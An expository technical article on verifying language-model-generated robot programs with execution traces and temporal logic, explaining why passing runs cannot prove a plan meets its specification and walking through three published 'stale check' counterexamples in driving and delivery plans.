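# Testing generated robot plans by their execution traces, and why corner cases escape it

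## Generated robot plans, specifications and execution traces

A generated robot plan is a program that a language model writes and a robot executes. The model receives a task in ordinary words, such as "bring my backpack back from the lounge", along with descriptions of the functions the robot offers, and returns code that calls them. In an early example, *Code as Policies* (2022), a model wrote Python that queried perception functions, did arithmetic on the results and called control functions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the development from that work to the coding agents that now write such programs for robot arms, drones and laboratory equipment.

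Before relying on a generated robot program, people want to know whether it does the task and follows certain rules along the way, for instance that the robot never drives on with a pedestrian in front of it. Testers commonly check this by running the program several times, recording each run, and checking every record against the written rule. Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, describe this as existing practice and warn that it may miss corner cases, meaning unusual runs in which the program breaks the rule.

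### Plans and the models that write them

A plan for the backpack task might look like this:

```python
def bring_backpack():
    start = get_current_location()
    go_to("lounge")
    if is_in_room("person") and is_in_room("backpack"):
        ask("person", "Could you put the backpack on my tray?",
            ["Done", "No"])
    go_to(start)
```

The code uses `get_current_location` and `is_in_room` to observe, and `go_to` and `ask` to act. The function names come from CodeBotler, a tool for programming indoor service robots, which Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2023) presented in *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots*. The code is easy to read, but `is_in_room` uses a neural network to interpret images, so the result of a simple `if` can depend on that network's output.

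A driving robot needs other functions. Yang and colleagues gave theirs one observation, `pedestrian_observed`, and two actions, `stop` and `velocity_publisher`, the second of which sends a speed command to the wheels. A simple plan for moving ahead could use them as follows:

```python
def drive_forward(n):
    for i in range(n):
        if pedestrian_observed():
            stop()
        else:
            velocity_publisher()
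```

A plan is a fixed text once a model has written it. The model, or generator, has its own error rate, separate from the plan's. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for a plan to turn right at an intersection, varied the random seed, and got two different programs. One kept the pedestrian rule in every case, and the other could break it. If a generator produces compliant plans half of the time, a given plan does not necessarily comply in half of its runs. It may always comply, or it may fail only rarely.

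The generator may also have stopped running by the time the robot works. In *RHO* (2026), by Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, coding agents develop a repository of robot code in a simulator, and for two of the three benchmarks the finished repository then runs with no model rewriting it. An earlier agent, CaP-Agent0, writes new code within each trial and corrects it using feedback, with up to 66 model calls, so it has no single plan to test. On seven simulated manipulation tasks, it succeeded in 68.29% of trials with feedback and in 24% when it had to write the code once and run it.

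Many robots have no plan in this sense. An end-to-end policy is a neural network, trained on demonstrations for example, that turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. Li and colleagues compare the approaches on the task of putting a coffee pot on a stove. The program contains explicit steps for finding the pot, choosing a grasp on the handle, lifting and lowering. If the user wants the pot on the left burner instead, changing the target in the code may be enough, provided the robot's functions can identify that burner. A trained policy has only its weights, with no such line to edit. In a third approach, a language model chooses one action at a time throughout the task, leaving only a transcript of the choices it made.

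Whether a coding agent controls a robot directly or writes a program to do it depends on the circumstances. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents on simulated robots, leaves the choice to the agent. Li and colleagues report that, in 1,489 sampled attempts, agents controlled the robot directly 61% of the time when the simulation paused between requests and they saw only sensor readings, but used a program 97% of the time when the simulation kept running. This is to be expected, since a program can react faster than a model that has to deliberate over each move.

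### Propositions, runs and traces

To test a rule by machine, a tester first has to reduce the robot's behaviour to propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "a person is in the room", "the robot is asking" or "the robot is publishing a velocity". Yang and colleagues tie each proposition to a function. `pedestrian_observed` corresponds to *pedestrian*, and `velocity_publisher` to *velocity* (they write "publish velocity"). In the examples here, *pedestrian* is true at a step if `pedestrian_observed` would return True there, whether or not the plan calls it. A simulator can supply that value at every step.

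A run is one execution of a plan from a starting situation, in simulation or on a robot, and a trace is the sequence recorded during that run. Some traces list the propositions that held at each step, and others list the function calls with their arguments. A specification is a requirement on the whole sequence. Testers usually write it in temporal logic, which adds operators about time to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→). Amir Pnueli proposed the logic in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Robot traces end, so the relevant variant is the one for finite traces, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi introduced in 2013. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) sets it out in full. Four of the variant's operators matter here.

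| Operator | True at a step if | Example | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | φ holds at this step and all later ones | G(ask → (person ∧ backpack)) | The robot asks for help only while a person and the backpack are both in the room. |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds at this step or a later one | F at_start | The robot gets back to where it started. |
| X φ (next) | φ holds at the following step | pedestrian → X ¬velocity | If a pedestrian is in view, the robot publishes no velocity at the next step. |
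| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | ¬ask U in_lounge | The robot reaches the lounge and asks nobody anything before then. |

Only X and U are basic. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, which means that φ never fails. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for safety in robot manipulation, uses the same four operators to state its requirements.

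The pedestrian rule from Yang and colleagues is G(pedestrian → X ¬velocity). Suppose `drive_forward(2)` runs while somebody is crossing and leaves four steps, one for each function call:

| Step | Call | Propositions that hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `pedestrian_observed()` returns True | pedestrian |
| 1 | `stop()` | pedestrian, stop |
| 2 | `pedestrian_observed()` returns False | none |
| 3 | `velocity_publisher()` | velocity |

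G requires the part in brackets to hold at all four steps. There is a pedestrian at steps 0 and 1, so *velocity* must be absent at steps 1 and 2, and it is. At steps 2 and 3 there is no pedestrian, and an "if … then" with a false condition counts as true. The trace therefore satisfies the formula. If *velocity* had appeared at step 2, the part in brackets would have failed at step 1, and one failure makes the G formula false.

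A checker that mishandles the end of a trace will report violations that never happened. Suppose the recording stops after step 1, with the pedestrian in view and the robot standing still. X now refers to a step that does not exist. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) distinguishes a strong next, which requires a following step, from a weak next, which is always true at the last step. Under the strong next, the robot fails the rule because the recording ended, even though it was standing still. Under the weak next it passes, as intended. It also passes if the condition is written as ¬X velocity, which means that there is no next step with a velocity in it.

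### RoboEval

RoboEval, a 2023 benchmark by Hu and colleagues, is an early and clear example of trace testing. It measures how well language models program service robots. Hu and colleagues saw that comparing a program's final output with the right answer was not enough. In their example, a robot is asked to check how many conference rooms have no markers. A program could announce the correct number without visiting a single room. A correct program has to go to every conference room and look before it answers, and only the sequence of calls shows whether it did.

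RoboEval has 16 tasks, each in five paraphrases, for a total of 80 prompts. Every task comes with several fixed world states. A world state lists the rooms, the objects in them, the objects the robot can pick up, and the people, with their locations and the answers they will give. The paper's detailed example has four world states for a task in which the robot offers office workers a snack and reports how many chose a savoury one. A symbolic simulator with no physics executes the program in each world state. `go_to` changes the robot's location in a data structure, `ask` returns the answer stored in the world state, and the simulator records the trace, a list of each call with its arguments.

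Each world state has its own temporal check. In one task, the robot must ask Alice, who is in her office, whether she would like lunch and, if she would, tell her to meet the user in the lobby. If she accepts, the trace must show the robot going to the office, asking about lunch and passing on the message, in that order. If she declines, the robot must still go to the office and then ask, but it must not pass on the message. One formula could cover both answers, but Hu and colleagues found such formulas tedious and error-prone to write. They found short checks for specific worlds easier to get right.

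The benchmark's main metric is pass@1, which estimates the probability that a single program from the generator is correct. The generator writes 50 programs for each prompt, and if 40 of them pass, pass@1 for that prompt is 0.8. This measures how often the generator succeeds on the prompt, not how often each program works, because a program in a fixed symbolic world will normally do the same thing every time. It also doesn't measure how often one of the 40 passing programs would fail in a building whose rooms and people differ from those listed.

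The five models in the study are long out of date, and their scores matter less now than the kinds of mistakes they made. GPT-4 produced no correct program for one of the 80 prompts, and StarCoder, an open model, produced none for 39. Wording mattered a good deal, and replacing "ask" with "inquire" seems to have been enough to stop some models from calling the `ask` function. Across models, the instruction "come back and tell me" failed most often. The incorrect programs often didn't store the starting location, which the first line of `bring_backpack` does, so they had no location to return to. Some sent the robot to a place the model had guessed from context, such as a kitchen that wasn't in the prompt.

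Hu and colleagues also tried checking programs in simulation before deployment. The simulator ran each new program five times, randomly varying the locations of people and movable objects and the answers people gave. If it found a Python error or an impossible action, such as picking up a second object with the gripper full, the generator had to write another program. All five models produced better programs when allowed more retries. But the check had no specification of the task, so it passed any program that ran without these errors, even if the program did the wrong thing.

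### Coding agents that write, run and repair

By 2026, systems had moved from generating a program in a single attempt to revising it in a loop. General-purpose coding agents, built for software work, now receive a robot's programming interface and work as a human engineer would. They write a program, run it, read the trace, repair the program and run it again. Some agents get little else. OpenRUA, a system described in *Embodied First Exam*, gives the agent only documentation, basic tools and a terminal connection to the robot's standard interface.

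*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) documents the loop in detail. For each call to a perception, planning or control function, the system's trace stores the inputs, outputs and return status and, where relevant, camera images from just before and after the call, candidate grasps and the motion planner's results. One simulated household robot kept failing to reach a radio it had to pick up. The trace showed that perception had located the radio correctly but the navigation calls had returned planning errors. The agent worked out that its target position was within about 20 cm of the table edge, inside the zone that collision avoidance blocks. It rewrote the approach to try several angles, and the next run succeeded.

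Because the agent keeps changing the program until its runs go well, success in those same runs is weak evidence that the program works. Lu and colleagues therefore separate the situations used for repair from those used for scoring. On LIBERO-Pro, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks with altered layouts and instructions, the agent develops the program on 15 starting situations per task, and the program is scored on 50 others. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) reports up to 75 development runs for one task under one kind of alteration, not counting an additional search over alternative programs.

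With Claude Opus 5.5, the average success rate across all 80 LIBERO-Pro tasks is 99%. Results for individual tasks are more informative about individual plans. With the older Claude Opus 5, one program for putting soup and sauce into a basket worked in 37 of 50 held-out situations, and a revised program worked in 47. For putting a mug in the microwave and closing it, both the first program and its revision scored 0 of 50. These fractions measure one plan's success over many situations, whereas pass@1 in RoboEval covers many plans over a handful of situations. Both are called "success rate" in the literature, so they are easy to confuse.

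Elmaaroufi and colleagues run a similar loop on a whole repository. The agent edits several files, tries them in the simulator, reads the error messages and submits a new version. The search keeps this version if it earns more reward than its parent on a small batch of tasks. In the search that produced their best Robosuite result, the agents executed candidate code 576 times. The final repository succeeded in 490 of 700 trials (70%). CaP-Agent0 reached 68.29% on the same tasks, using many model calls.

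In the test-driven variant, described in *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi, 2026), one model writes a navigation program and another repairs either the code or the prompt until every test passes or 20 iterations are up. In the two-dimensional version, the tests inspect the code for banned libraries, check the path planner, and then run the robot on a fixed map, where it must come within 20 pixels of the goal in 2,500 steps without a collision. In one logged attempt with GPT-5.2, the first program failed to reach the goal, and after a direct edit the robot ended up even further away. The repair model then added rules to the prompt, including one to stop and turn when an obstacle is close ahead. After one more edit, all tests passed and the controller was logged as ready to deploy. All five attempts with GPT-5.2 produced a passing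 program by the fifth iteration. The loop accepts a program only if it passes every test, so every accepted program has a clean record.

### Why runs are the usual evidence

Ordinary software often comes with a test suite that an agent can run after every change. Li and colleagues point out that robot programs have no such suite, so somebody must execute them on a robot or in a simulator to find out whether they work. Testing this way requires the program, a place to run it and some way to judge the result. The main alternative, model checking, examines every run of a finite model of the plan and its surroundings, and somebody has to supply that model first. Yang and colleagues note that traditional program verification requires users to provide complete knowledge of the task, which many of them lack. For example, few people could write down every state a shared lounge can be in and every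 way it can change. A simulator also has built-in assumptions about the world, but the tester can use it without spelling them out as states and transitions.

A failed run can also show the agent where to start repairing. On LIBERO-Pro with Claude Opus 4.6, Lu and colleagues report that average success rose from 14% to 62% when they added the engine that records traces and re-runs repairs. Li and colleagues caution that the same step also added a library of stored fixes, so the traces may not account for the whole gain.

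Most of these runs take place in simulation, where code can reset the scene and judge success with little effort. When the ASPIRE agent learned to solve a Rubik's Cube on a real two-armed robot, a person had to scramble the cube and reset the scene between its three episodes.

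## Why passing runs do not establish that a plan satisfies its specification

Suppose a tester runs a driving plan twenty times, with pedestrians in different places, and all twenty traces satisfy the pedestrian rule. The tester would like to conclude that the plan satisfies the rule. Written out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. Every observed trace satisfies the specification.
2. A plan satisfies a specification if and only if every trace the plan can produce satisfies it.
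3. If the observed traces satisfy the specification, so do all the other traces the plan can produce.

The twenty runs establish the first premise, and the second is a standard definition. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of state sequences. A program has the property if the set contains every sequence the program can generate. Yang and colleagues use the same definition for robot plans. The third premise, called the "coverage premise" from here on, still needs justification.

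Let O be the set of observed traces, T the set of all traces the plan can produce, and S the set of traces that satisfy the specification. The passing runs show that O ⊆ S, but the plan satisfies its specification only if T ⊆ S. O is usually only a small part of T, so the runs do not establish whether the rest of T lies in S. Inferring T ⊆ S from O ⊆ S requires the coverage premise, which the twenty traces do not imply.

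People check traces anyway, partly because it is much easier than checking a whole system. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) describes checking a trace as deciding whether one sequence belongs to a set, and checking a system as deciding whether one set of sequences lies inside another. For most logics, the first task takes far less computation.

### Dijkstra's multiplier

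The best-known version of this argument is in Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), which describes a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, or about 18 million billion. Each took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester can sample only a negligible fraction, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ..."

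Dijkstra's remark originally applied to a mechanism that the tester treats as a black box, a condition that the quotation alone leaves out. His remedy was to look inside. His lecture *On the reliability of programs* explains that somebody who studies the internal structure may become convinced that if certain cases work, "all others must work as well". This is the coverage premise, and the support for it comes from reasoning about the program.

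Dijkstra also explained that we should want such a strong claim because nobody knows in advance which multiplications the multiplier will have to perform, even though it will perform almost none of the possible ones in its lifetime. Similarly, a delivery robot will meet very few of the possible arrangements of people and backpacks, but its owner can't predict which ones.

### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

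How much a single run can show depends on the kind of specification. Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider defined both precisely for infinite traces. Their definitions also cover programs that terminate, which they treat as repeating their final state forever.

Once a run violates a safety property, nothing that happens later can repair the violation. Formally, P is a safety property if every infinite trace outside P has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can bring back into P. For the pedestrian rule, G(pedestrian → X ¬velocity), any recording with *pedestrian* at one step and *velocity* at the next is a bad prefix, however well the robot drives afterwards.

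If the recording is accurate, one bad prefix is therefore enough to refute the claim that T ⊆ S, because it shows that T contains a trace outside S. A passing run adds at most one trace to O, so even after thousands of passing runs, the unobserved part of T may still contain a violation.

A clean trace may also be incomplete. If the recording ends while the plan is still running, the trace shows only that the robot has not broken the rule yet. The tester can solve this by recording until the plan terminates, but that is impossible for a robot that patrols a building indefinitely.

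Liveness properties have no bad prefixes at all. P is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that puts the whole trace in P. Take G(pedestrian → F stop), which requires that whenever a pedestrian is in view, the robot eventually stops. Alpern and Schneider call this form "leads-to" and count it as liveness. To see that a finite trace cannot decide it, take any recording and continue it in two ways:

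- The robot stops at every later step, forever. Every pedestrian, including any in the recording, now has a stop at the same step or later, so the whole trace satisfies the formula.
- A pedestrian is in view at every later step and the robot never stops again. The whole trace violates the formula, however well the recording went.

Every finite trace can continue in a way that satisfies the formula or in a way that violates it, so no recording proves or refutes the formula. Even if a recording shows the robot driving past ten pedestrians, the robot has not violated the formula, because it might still stop later.

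People who write such a requirement rarely mean to allow that, so they usually add a deadline. The formula G(pedestrian → (stop ∨ X stop ∨ X X stop)), where ∨ stands for "or", requires a stop at the same step as the pedestrian or within the next two. It is a safety property, and three consecutive steps with a pedestrian at the first and no stop at any of them violate it. A test script that fails a robot for not stopping within a minute is checking a deadline like this, even if the written requirement has none.

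Many specifications combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the "until" formula ¬ask U in_lounge combines the safety property that the robot asks nobody anything before it reaches the lounge with the liveness property that it gets there. A recording can show that the robot violated the safety property, but if it stops before the robot reaches the lounge, we can't tell whether the liveness property holds.

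### Verdicts on unfinished traces

A checker limited to the verdicts "true" and "false" must return one of them even when the trace so far does not determine which is correct. Bauer and colleagues avoid this by adding a third verdict, "undecided". The verdict is false if every infinite continuation of the trace violates the formula, true if every continuation satisfies it, and undecided otherwise. A trace with the verdict true is called a good prefix, and a trace with the verdict false is called a bad prefix.

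One way to compute the verdicts is to rewrite the formula after each step, keeping only what the rest of the trace must satisfy. If R is the pedestrian rule, a step with no pedestrian leaves R unchanged. A step with a pedestrian leaves ¬velocity ∧ R, which reduces to false if the robot publishes a velocity at the next step. No step reduces R to true, so the verdict on a clean trace stays undecided however long the recording runs.

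With G(pedestrian → F stop), the remainder switches between the formula itself and F stop together with the formula, and never reduces to true or false. By contrast, ¬ask U in_lounge reduces to true as soon as the robot reaches the lounge without having asked anyone. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, used a proof assistant to prove that this rewriting yields exactly the three-valued verdicts. The proof requires the checker to recognise every remainder that is always true or always false, and recognising them can be slow in practice.

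For a formula like G(pedestrian → F stop), a verdict that is always "undecided" doesn't help a tester much. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, therefore split it into "presumably true" and "presumably false". The verdict is presumably true if the robot has stopped after every pedestrian so far, and presumably false if it still has to stop for one. Either verdict can change at the next step.

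Finite-trace logic interprets the recording as the complete execution, so "eventually" means by the last step, and G(pedestrian → F stop) is either true or false on every trace. The table compares the approaches on two-step traces.

| Specification | Trace | Three verdicts | Four verdicts | Finite-trace logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(pedestrian → X ¬velocity) | pedestrian, then stop | undecided | presumably true | true |
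| G(pedestrian → X ¬velocity) | pedestrian, then velocity | false | false | false |
| G(pedestrian → F stop) | pedestrian, then stop | undecided | presumably true | true |
| G(pedestrian → F stop) | pedestrian, then velocity | undecided | presumably false | false |
| ¬ask U in_lounge | none, then in_lounge | true | true | true |
| ¬ask U in_lounge | none, then none | undecided | presumably false | false |

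Evaluating formulas on finite traces gives definite answers, but it changes the meaning of some formulas. On infinite traces, G F in_lounge requires a patrolling robot to keep returning to the lounge. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* shows that a formula of this form holds on a finite trace exactly when its condition is true at the last step, which here means that the robot is in the lounge. A robot that visits the lounge once, just before the recording stops, therefore passes, while one that has visited every ten minutes but is in the corridor at the end fails.

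Amjad and colleagues argue against using finite-trace logic for monitoring, because a monitored system keeps running after the observation ends. Their objection applies to the patrolling robot, but not to `drive_forward(5)`, which returns after five rounds and leaves a complete trace. A tester who uses finite-trace logic should therefore know whether each run finished or hit a time limit.

Safety rules can also be written to refer to earlier steps instead of later ones. Cohen and Peled, in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, have language models write trace checkers for rules of this type. The pedestrian rule would become "whenever the robot publishes a velocity, there was no pedestrian at the previous step." A checker can evaluate this at every step without knowing the next one, so there is no need to decide how to treat a missing next step.

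These choices affect how a checker evaluates a single trace, but they don't show that the tested traces cover everything the plan can do. Even if all twenty runs finished and the checker returned a definite "true" for each, the tester would know only that those twenty traces satisfy the specification. Cohen and Peled accept this limit for their own checkers, which are simpler than model checking but do not offer the same guarantee.

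### When a finite set of tests is enough

A tester can sometimes establish the coverage premise by running every case. In *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, Hillel Wayne discusses Dijkstra's remark and notes that if a function has finitely many possible inputs, trying them all proves it correct.

`drive_forward(5)` is small enough to test exhaustively. It calls `pedestrian_observed` five times and gets True or False each time, so there are 2^5 = 32 possible sequences of answers. The plan is deterministic, meaning the same answers always lead to the same calls. In a simulator that lets the tester set each answer, 32 runs produce every sequence of calls the plan can make.

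To cover every trace, the tester must also account for a pedestrian coming into view during an action, when the plan makes no observations. The plan makes ten calls, five to observe and five to act. With a yes or no at each call, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible traces, few enough for a computer to check easily. All of them satisfy the pedestrian rule, because the plan publishes a velocity only directly after an observation that returned False. For this plan, clean traces from the full set therefore prove the claim.

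The number of possible input sequences quickly becomes too large to test exhaustively. A plan that makes three yes/no observations at each of ten steps has 2^30 sequences, about 1.07 billion. Running them all would take 34 years at one simulated run per second, or about 12 days at a thousand per second. A fourth observation at each step raises the total to 2^40, which would take some 35 years even at a thousand runs per second. Numerical inputs such as distances increase the number further, because each can take many values.

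Reading the plan's code can reduce the number of runs again. If the code never uses one of the three observations, and the specification doesn't mention it either, 2^20 runs (about a million) are enough. The tester then avoids more than a billion runs by reasoning briefly about the program, much as Dijkstra recommended.

So far the runs have had a fixed length. In 1978 Tsun Chow published a result that covers runs of any length, on certain conditions. The specification has to be a finite-state machine, which fixes the correct output for every sequence of inputs. It has n states, none of them redundant. The tester cannot see inside the implementation, but assumes that it is deterministic, has no more than m internal states (with m at least n), accepts the same inputs and can be reset reliably to its starting state. Chow's method builds each test from three pieces:

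- an opening sequence of inputs, chosen so that the tests together reach every state of the specification and try every transition;
- a middle sequence, running through all combinations of up to m − n further inputs, to expose any extra states in the implementation;
- a closing sequence that tells the specification's states apart by their outputs.

If the implementation gives the right outputs on this finite set of tests, it gives the right outputs on every input sequence, however long. The middle piece makes the number of tests grow quickly. With ten possible inputs, each extra state the tester allows for multiplies that number by roughly ten.

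For a safety property, the same kind of guarantee follows from a simpler argument. Suppose a deterministic plan has at most 10 internal states and reads one yes/no observation, *pedestrian*, at each step. A checker for the pedestrian rule has to store only whether there was a pedestrian at the previous step, so it needs 2 states. Together, the plan and checker have at most 20 combined states. If any run violates the rule, some run violates it within 20 steps. A longer run to a first violation would visit some combined state twice, and removing the steps between those visits would leave a shorter run to the same violation. Running the plan on all 2^20 input sequences of length 20 therefore shows whether a run of any length can violate the rule.

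The weak point is the bound on the number of states, which black-box testing cannot establish. A plan could contain a counter that makes it behave properly for 1,000 pedestrians and ignore the next one, and it would still pass every 20-step test. Someone with only the traces could not tell this plan from a good one, though reading the code would reveal the counter at once.

The other conditions are also harder to meet on a robot than in theory. If the same inputs can lead to different behaviour, for example because of timing, one run per input sequence is not enough. If a person has to reset the scene, a million runs are infeasible.

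### Whether the argument proves too much

Engineers rely on tests all the time, with good results, but this standard may seem to imply that nobody could learn anything from experience. In *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, Brucker (2016) questions the habit of citing Dijkstra to rank proof above testing, and asks readers which aircraft they would take. Few people would happily board one that had never flown, whatever its makers had proved about the software.

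But this argument rules out only the inference from a sample of traces to all traces. Tests can still support a claim about probability. If the tester draws situations at random from a stated distribution, a long series of runs without violations is good evidence that violations are rare in that distribution, though they may still be possible. A plan that violates its specification once in a million runs on average has a 99.9% chance of passing a thousand independent tests.

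Clean runs can make it more likely that the plan is fully correct, but how much more depends on how often we assume faulty plans violate the rule, which the traces don't show. If half of a generator's plans are correct and each faulty one violates the rule in 10% of its runs, twenty clean runs raise the probability that a given plan is correct from 50% to about 89%. If the faulty plans violate the rule in only one run in a thousand, the same twenty clean runs raise it to just 50.5%.

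In other fields, engineers can often infer from one test how something will behave under similar conditions. A beam that carries ten tonnes will normally carry nine, so one test covers a range of loads. Programs do not have this regularity by default. A single comparison in the code can make a plan behave differently when a pedestrian is 1.99 metres away than at 2.00, so passing a test at 2.00 metres does not show how the plan behaves at 1.99 unless somebody has checked the code for such a comparison.

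How likely a plan needs to be correct depends on what is at stake and on how many parts have to work together. Dijkstra pointed out that if each of a program's N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of about p^N. If 100 plans are each independently 99% likely to be correct, the chance that all of them are correct is about 37%.

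## How a corner case arises in a generated plan

Three published counterexamples are detailed enough to follow step by step. Two involve Yang and colleagues' driving and delivery robots, and the third comes from an earlier paper by an overlapping team at the University of Texas at Austin. The researchers found all three by model checking. Each plan seems sensible and works in many situations, but has at least one run that breaks the rule it is meant to follow.

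### A second pedestrian

Of the two right-turn programs that Yang and colleagues got from GPT-4o-mini, the one that can break the pedestrian rule ends like this, after some variable assignments:

```python
def turn_right_90_degrees_1():
    ...
    if pedestrian_observed():
        stop()
    velocity_publisher(linear, angular)
```

The arguments `linear` and `angular` set the forward speed and the rate of turn. Under this plan, the robot looks for a pedestrian, stops if it finds one, and then turns. The last line is outside the `if`, so it runs whether or not the robot finds a pedestrian. After a stop, the robot moves off without looking again.

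In the counterexample to the rule, G(pedestrian → X ¬velocity), another pedestrian arrives after the robot has stopped for the first.

| Step | Call | In front of the robot | Propositions that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `pedestrian_observed()` returns True | the first pedestrian is crossing | pedestrian |
| 1 | `stop()` | the first pedestrian leaves and a second steps out | pedestrian, stop |
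| 2 | `velocity_publisher(...)` | the second pedestrian is crossing | pedestrian, velocity |

A pedestrian is present at step 1 and the plan sends a velocity at step 2, so these three steps are a bad prefix. If nobody is in view at step 0, the plan skips the stop and sends the velocity immediately after an observation that returned False, which the rule allows.

How rare the violation is depends on what `stop` does. If it only sets the speed to zero and returns at once, the first pedestrian will usually still be in view when the next line runs. The plan then breaks the rule nearly every time it meets a pedestrian, and a few tests would reveal the problem. The violation is a corner case only if `stop` holds the robot until the first pedestrian has gone, because a violation then requires a second pedestrian.

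The other program satisfies the rule:

```python
def turn_right_90_degrees_2():
    ...
    while True:
        if pedestrian_observed():
            stop()
        else:
            velocity_publisher(linear, angular)
```

As in `drive_forward`, the loop returns to the observation after a stop, so a second pedestrian causes a second stop. A smaller change to the faulty plan would also have worked, namely replacing `if` with `while`:

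```python
    while pedestrian_observed():
        stop()
    velocity_publisher(linear, angular)
```

This version differs from the faulty one by a single word, which gives an idea of how easy the fault is to overlook.

The `while True` loop in the compliant program has no exit, and the pedestrian rule does not require one. A robot that never moved would also satisfy the rule. Completing the turn is a separate requirement that needs its own specification.

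### The missing backpack

For the delivery robot, Yang and colleagues used the CodeBotler tool to generate plans for the task "bring my backpack back from the lounge". One of them was:

```python
def bring_backpack_1():
    start_loc = get_current_location()
    go_to("lounge")
    if is_in_room("backpack"):
        while True:
            if is_in_room("person"):
                response = ask("Could you put my backpack in the basket?")
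                if response == "Yes":
                    break
            time.sleep(1)
    go_to(start_loc)
```

The specification, G(¬(person ∧ backpack) → ¬ask), restates the earlier rule that the robot asks only while a person and the backpack are both in the room.

The plan checks for the backpack once, before the loop, and then checks for a person on every pass. In the counterexample, the first person the robot asks takes the backpack and answers "no". Leaving out the one-second pause, the run from the robot's arrival in the lounge looks like this:

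| Step | Call | Propositions that hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `is_in_room("backpack")` returns True | person, backpack |
| 1 | `is_in_room("person")` returns True | person, backpack |
| 2 | `ask(...)` returns "No", and the person then leaves with the backpack | person, backpack, ask |
| 3 | `is_in_room("person")` returns True, because somebody else has come in | person |
| 4 | `ask(...)` | person, ask |

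At step 4 the robot asks somebody to load a backpack that is no longer there. The loop ends only when somebody answers "Yes", so the robot will keep asking whoever is in the lounge until a person says yes by mistake or as a joke, and then it will drive back with an empty basket.

The shorter `bring_backpack` plan at the start of this reference cannot fail this way, because the robot asks only once and then leaves. The loop makes the longer plan more useful, since one refusal no longer ends the task, but it also lets the robot ask again long after it last looked for the backpack.

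The compliant plan has the check inside the loop:

```python
def bring_backpack_2():
    start_loc = get_current_location()
    go_to("lounge")
    while True:
        if is_in_room("backpack") and is_in_room("person"):
            response = ask(...)
            if response == "Yes":
                go_to(start_loc)
                return
        if not is_in_room("backpack"):
            go_to(start_loc)
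            return
        time.sleep(1)
```

If the first person walks off with the backpack, the second `if` sends the robot home. But neither plan checks the basket before the robot drives back, so if someone says "Yes" and does nothing, the robot returns empty. The specification allows this because its only rules are about when the robot may ask.

### A right turn after the light has changed

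Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, had Llama 2 7B, a small open model, write driving instructions as numbered steps in English. A second query to the model rephrased the steps using a fixed list of propositions and actions, and a parser turned the result into a state machine that controls the car. In the notation of the other examples, the first instructions for "turn right at the traffic light" amount to this:

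```python
def turn_right_at_light_1():
    while not green_light():
        wait()
    go_straight()
    while car_from_left():
        wait()
    while pedestrian_at_right():
        wait()
    turn_right()
```

The relevant rule is G((car_from_left ∨ pedestrian_at_right) → ¬turn_right). The instructions cover everything the rule mentions, and even start with the light. But they deal with one hazard at a time, and the car never goes back to a hazard it has already dealt with. The model checker found that the light can turn red again, and a car can come from the left, just after the controller has been checking or waiting for pedestrians. With a pedestrian on the crossing, for instance:

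| Step | Around the car | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | light green, no car from the left, pedestrian at right | looks for a car from the left and finds none |
| 1 | light green, no car from the left, pedestrian at right | waits for the pedestrian |
| 2 | light red, car from the left, no pedestrian | turns right |

The car comes because the light has changed, although the rule does not include the light. In the researchers' model of the intersection, cars come from the left when the robot's own light is not green, as one would expect when the other road has right of way. So the longer the pedestrian takes, the more likely it is that the light has changed and the robot's earlier look to the left is no longer useful.

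The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 on pairs of its own answers, teaching it to prefer the answer that satisfied more rules. The instructions it wrote afterwards combine the two checks:

```python
def turn_right_at_light_2():
    green_light()
    while car_from_left() or pedestrian_at_right():
        wait()
    turn_right()
```

This controller satisfies all 15 of the paper's rules. It observes the light but ignores the result, so it will turn right on red if the way is clear. The rules permit this, as does the law in most of the United States. One rule forbids a right turn without a green light, but only if a car is coming from the left. In places where turning right on red is illegal, the same controller would break the law and still pass every check.

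### A check that goes out of date

All three plans check a condition once and rely on the result after the condition may have changed. I call this fault a stale check.

| Plan | Last check | What takes time in between | Action that relies on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turn_right_90_degrees_1` | is there a pedestrian? | `stop()` | publishing a velocity |
| `bring_backpack_1` | is the backpack in the room? | the first question, and the pause | asking again |
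| `turn_right_at_light_1` | is a car coming from the left? | waiting for a pedestrian | turning right |

The driving plan is the most extreme case, because its only observation showed that the way was blocked. The plan relies on the stop having solved that problem.

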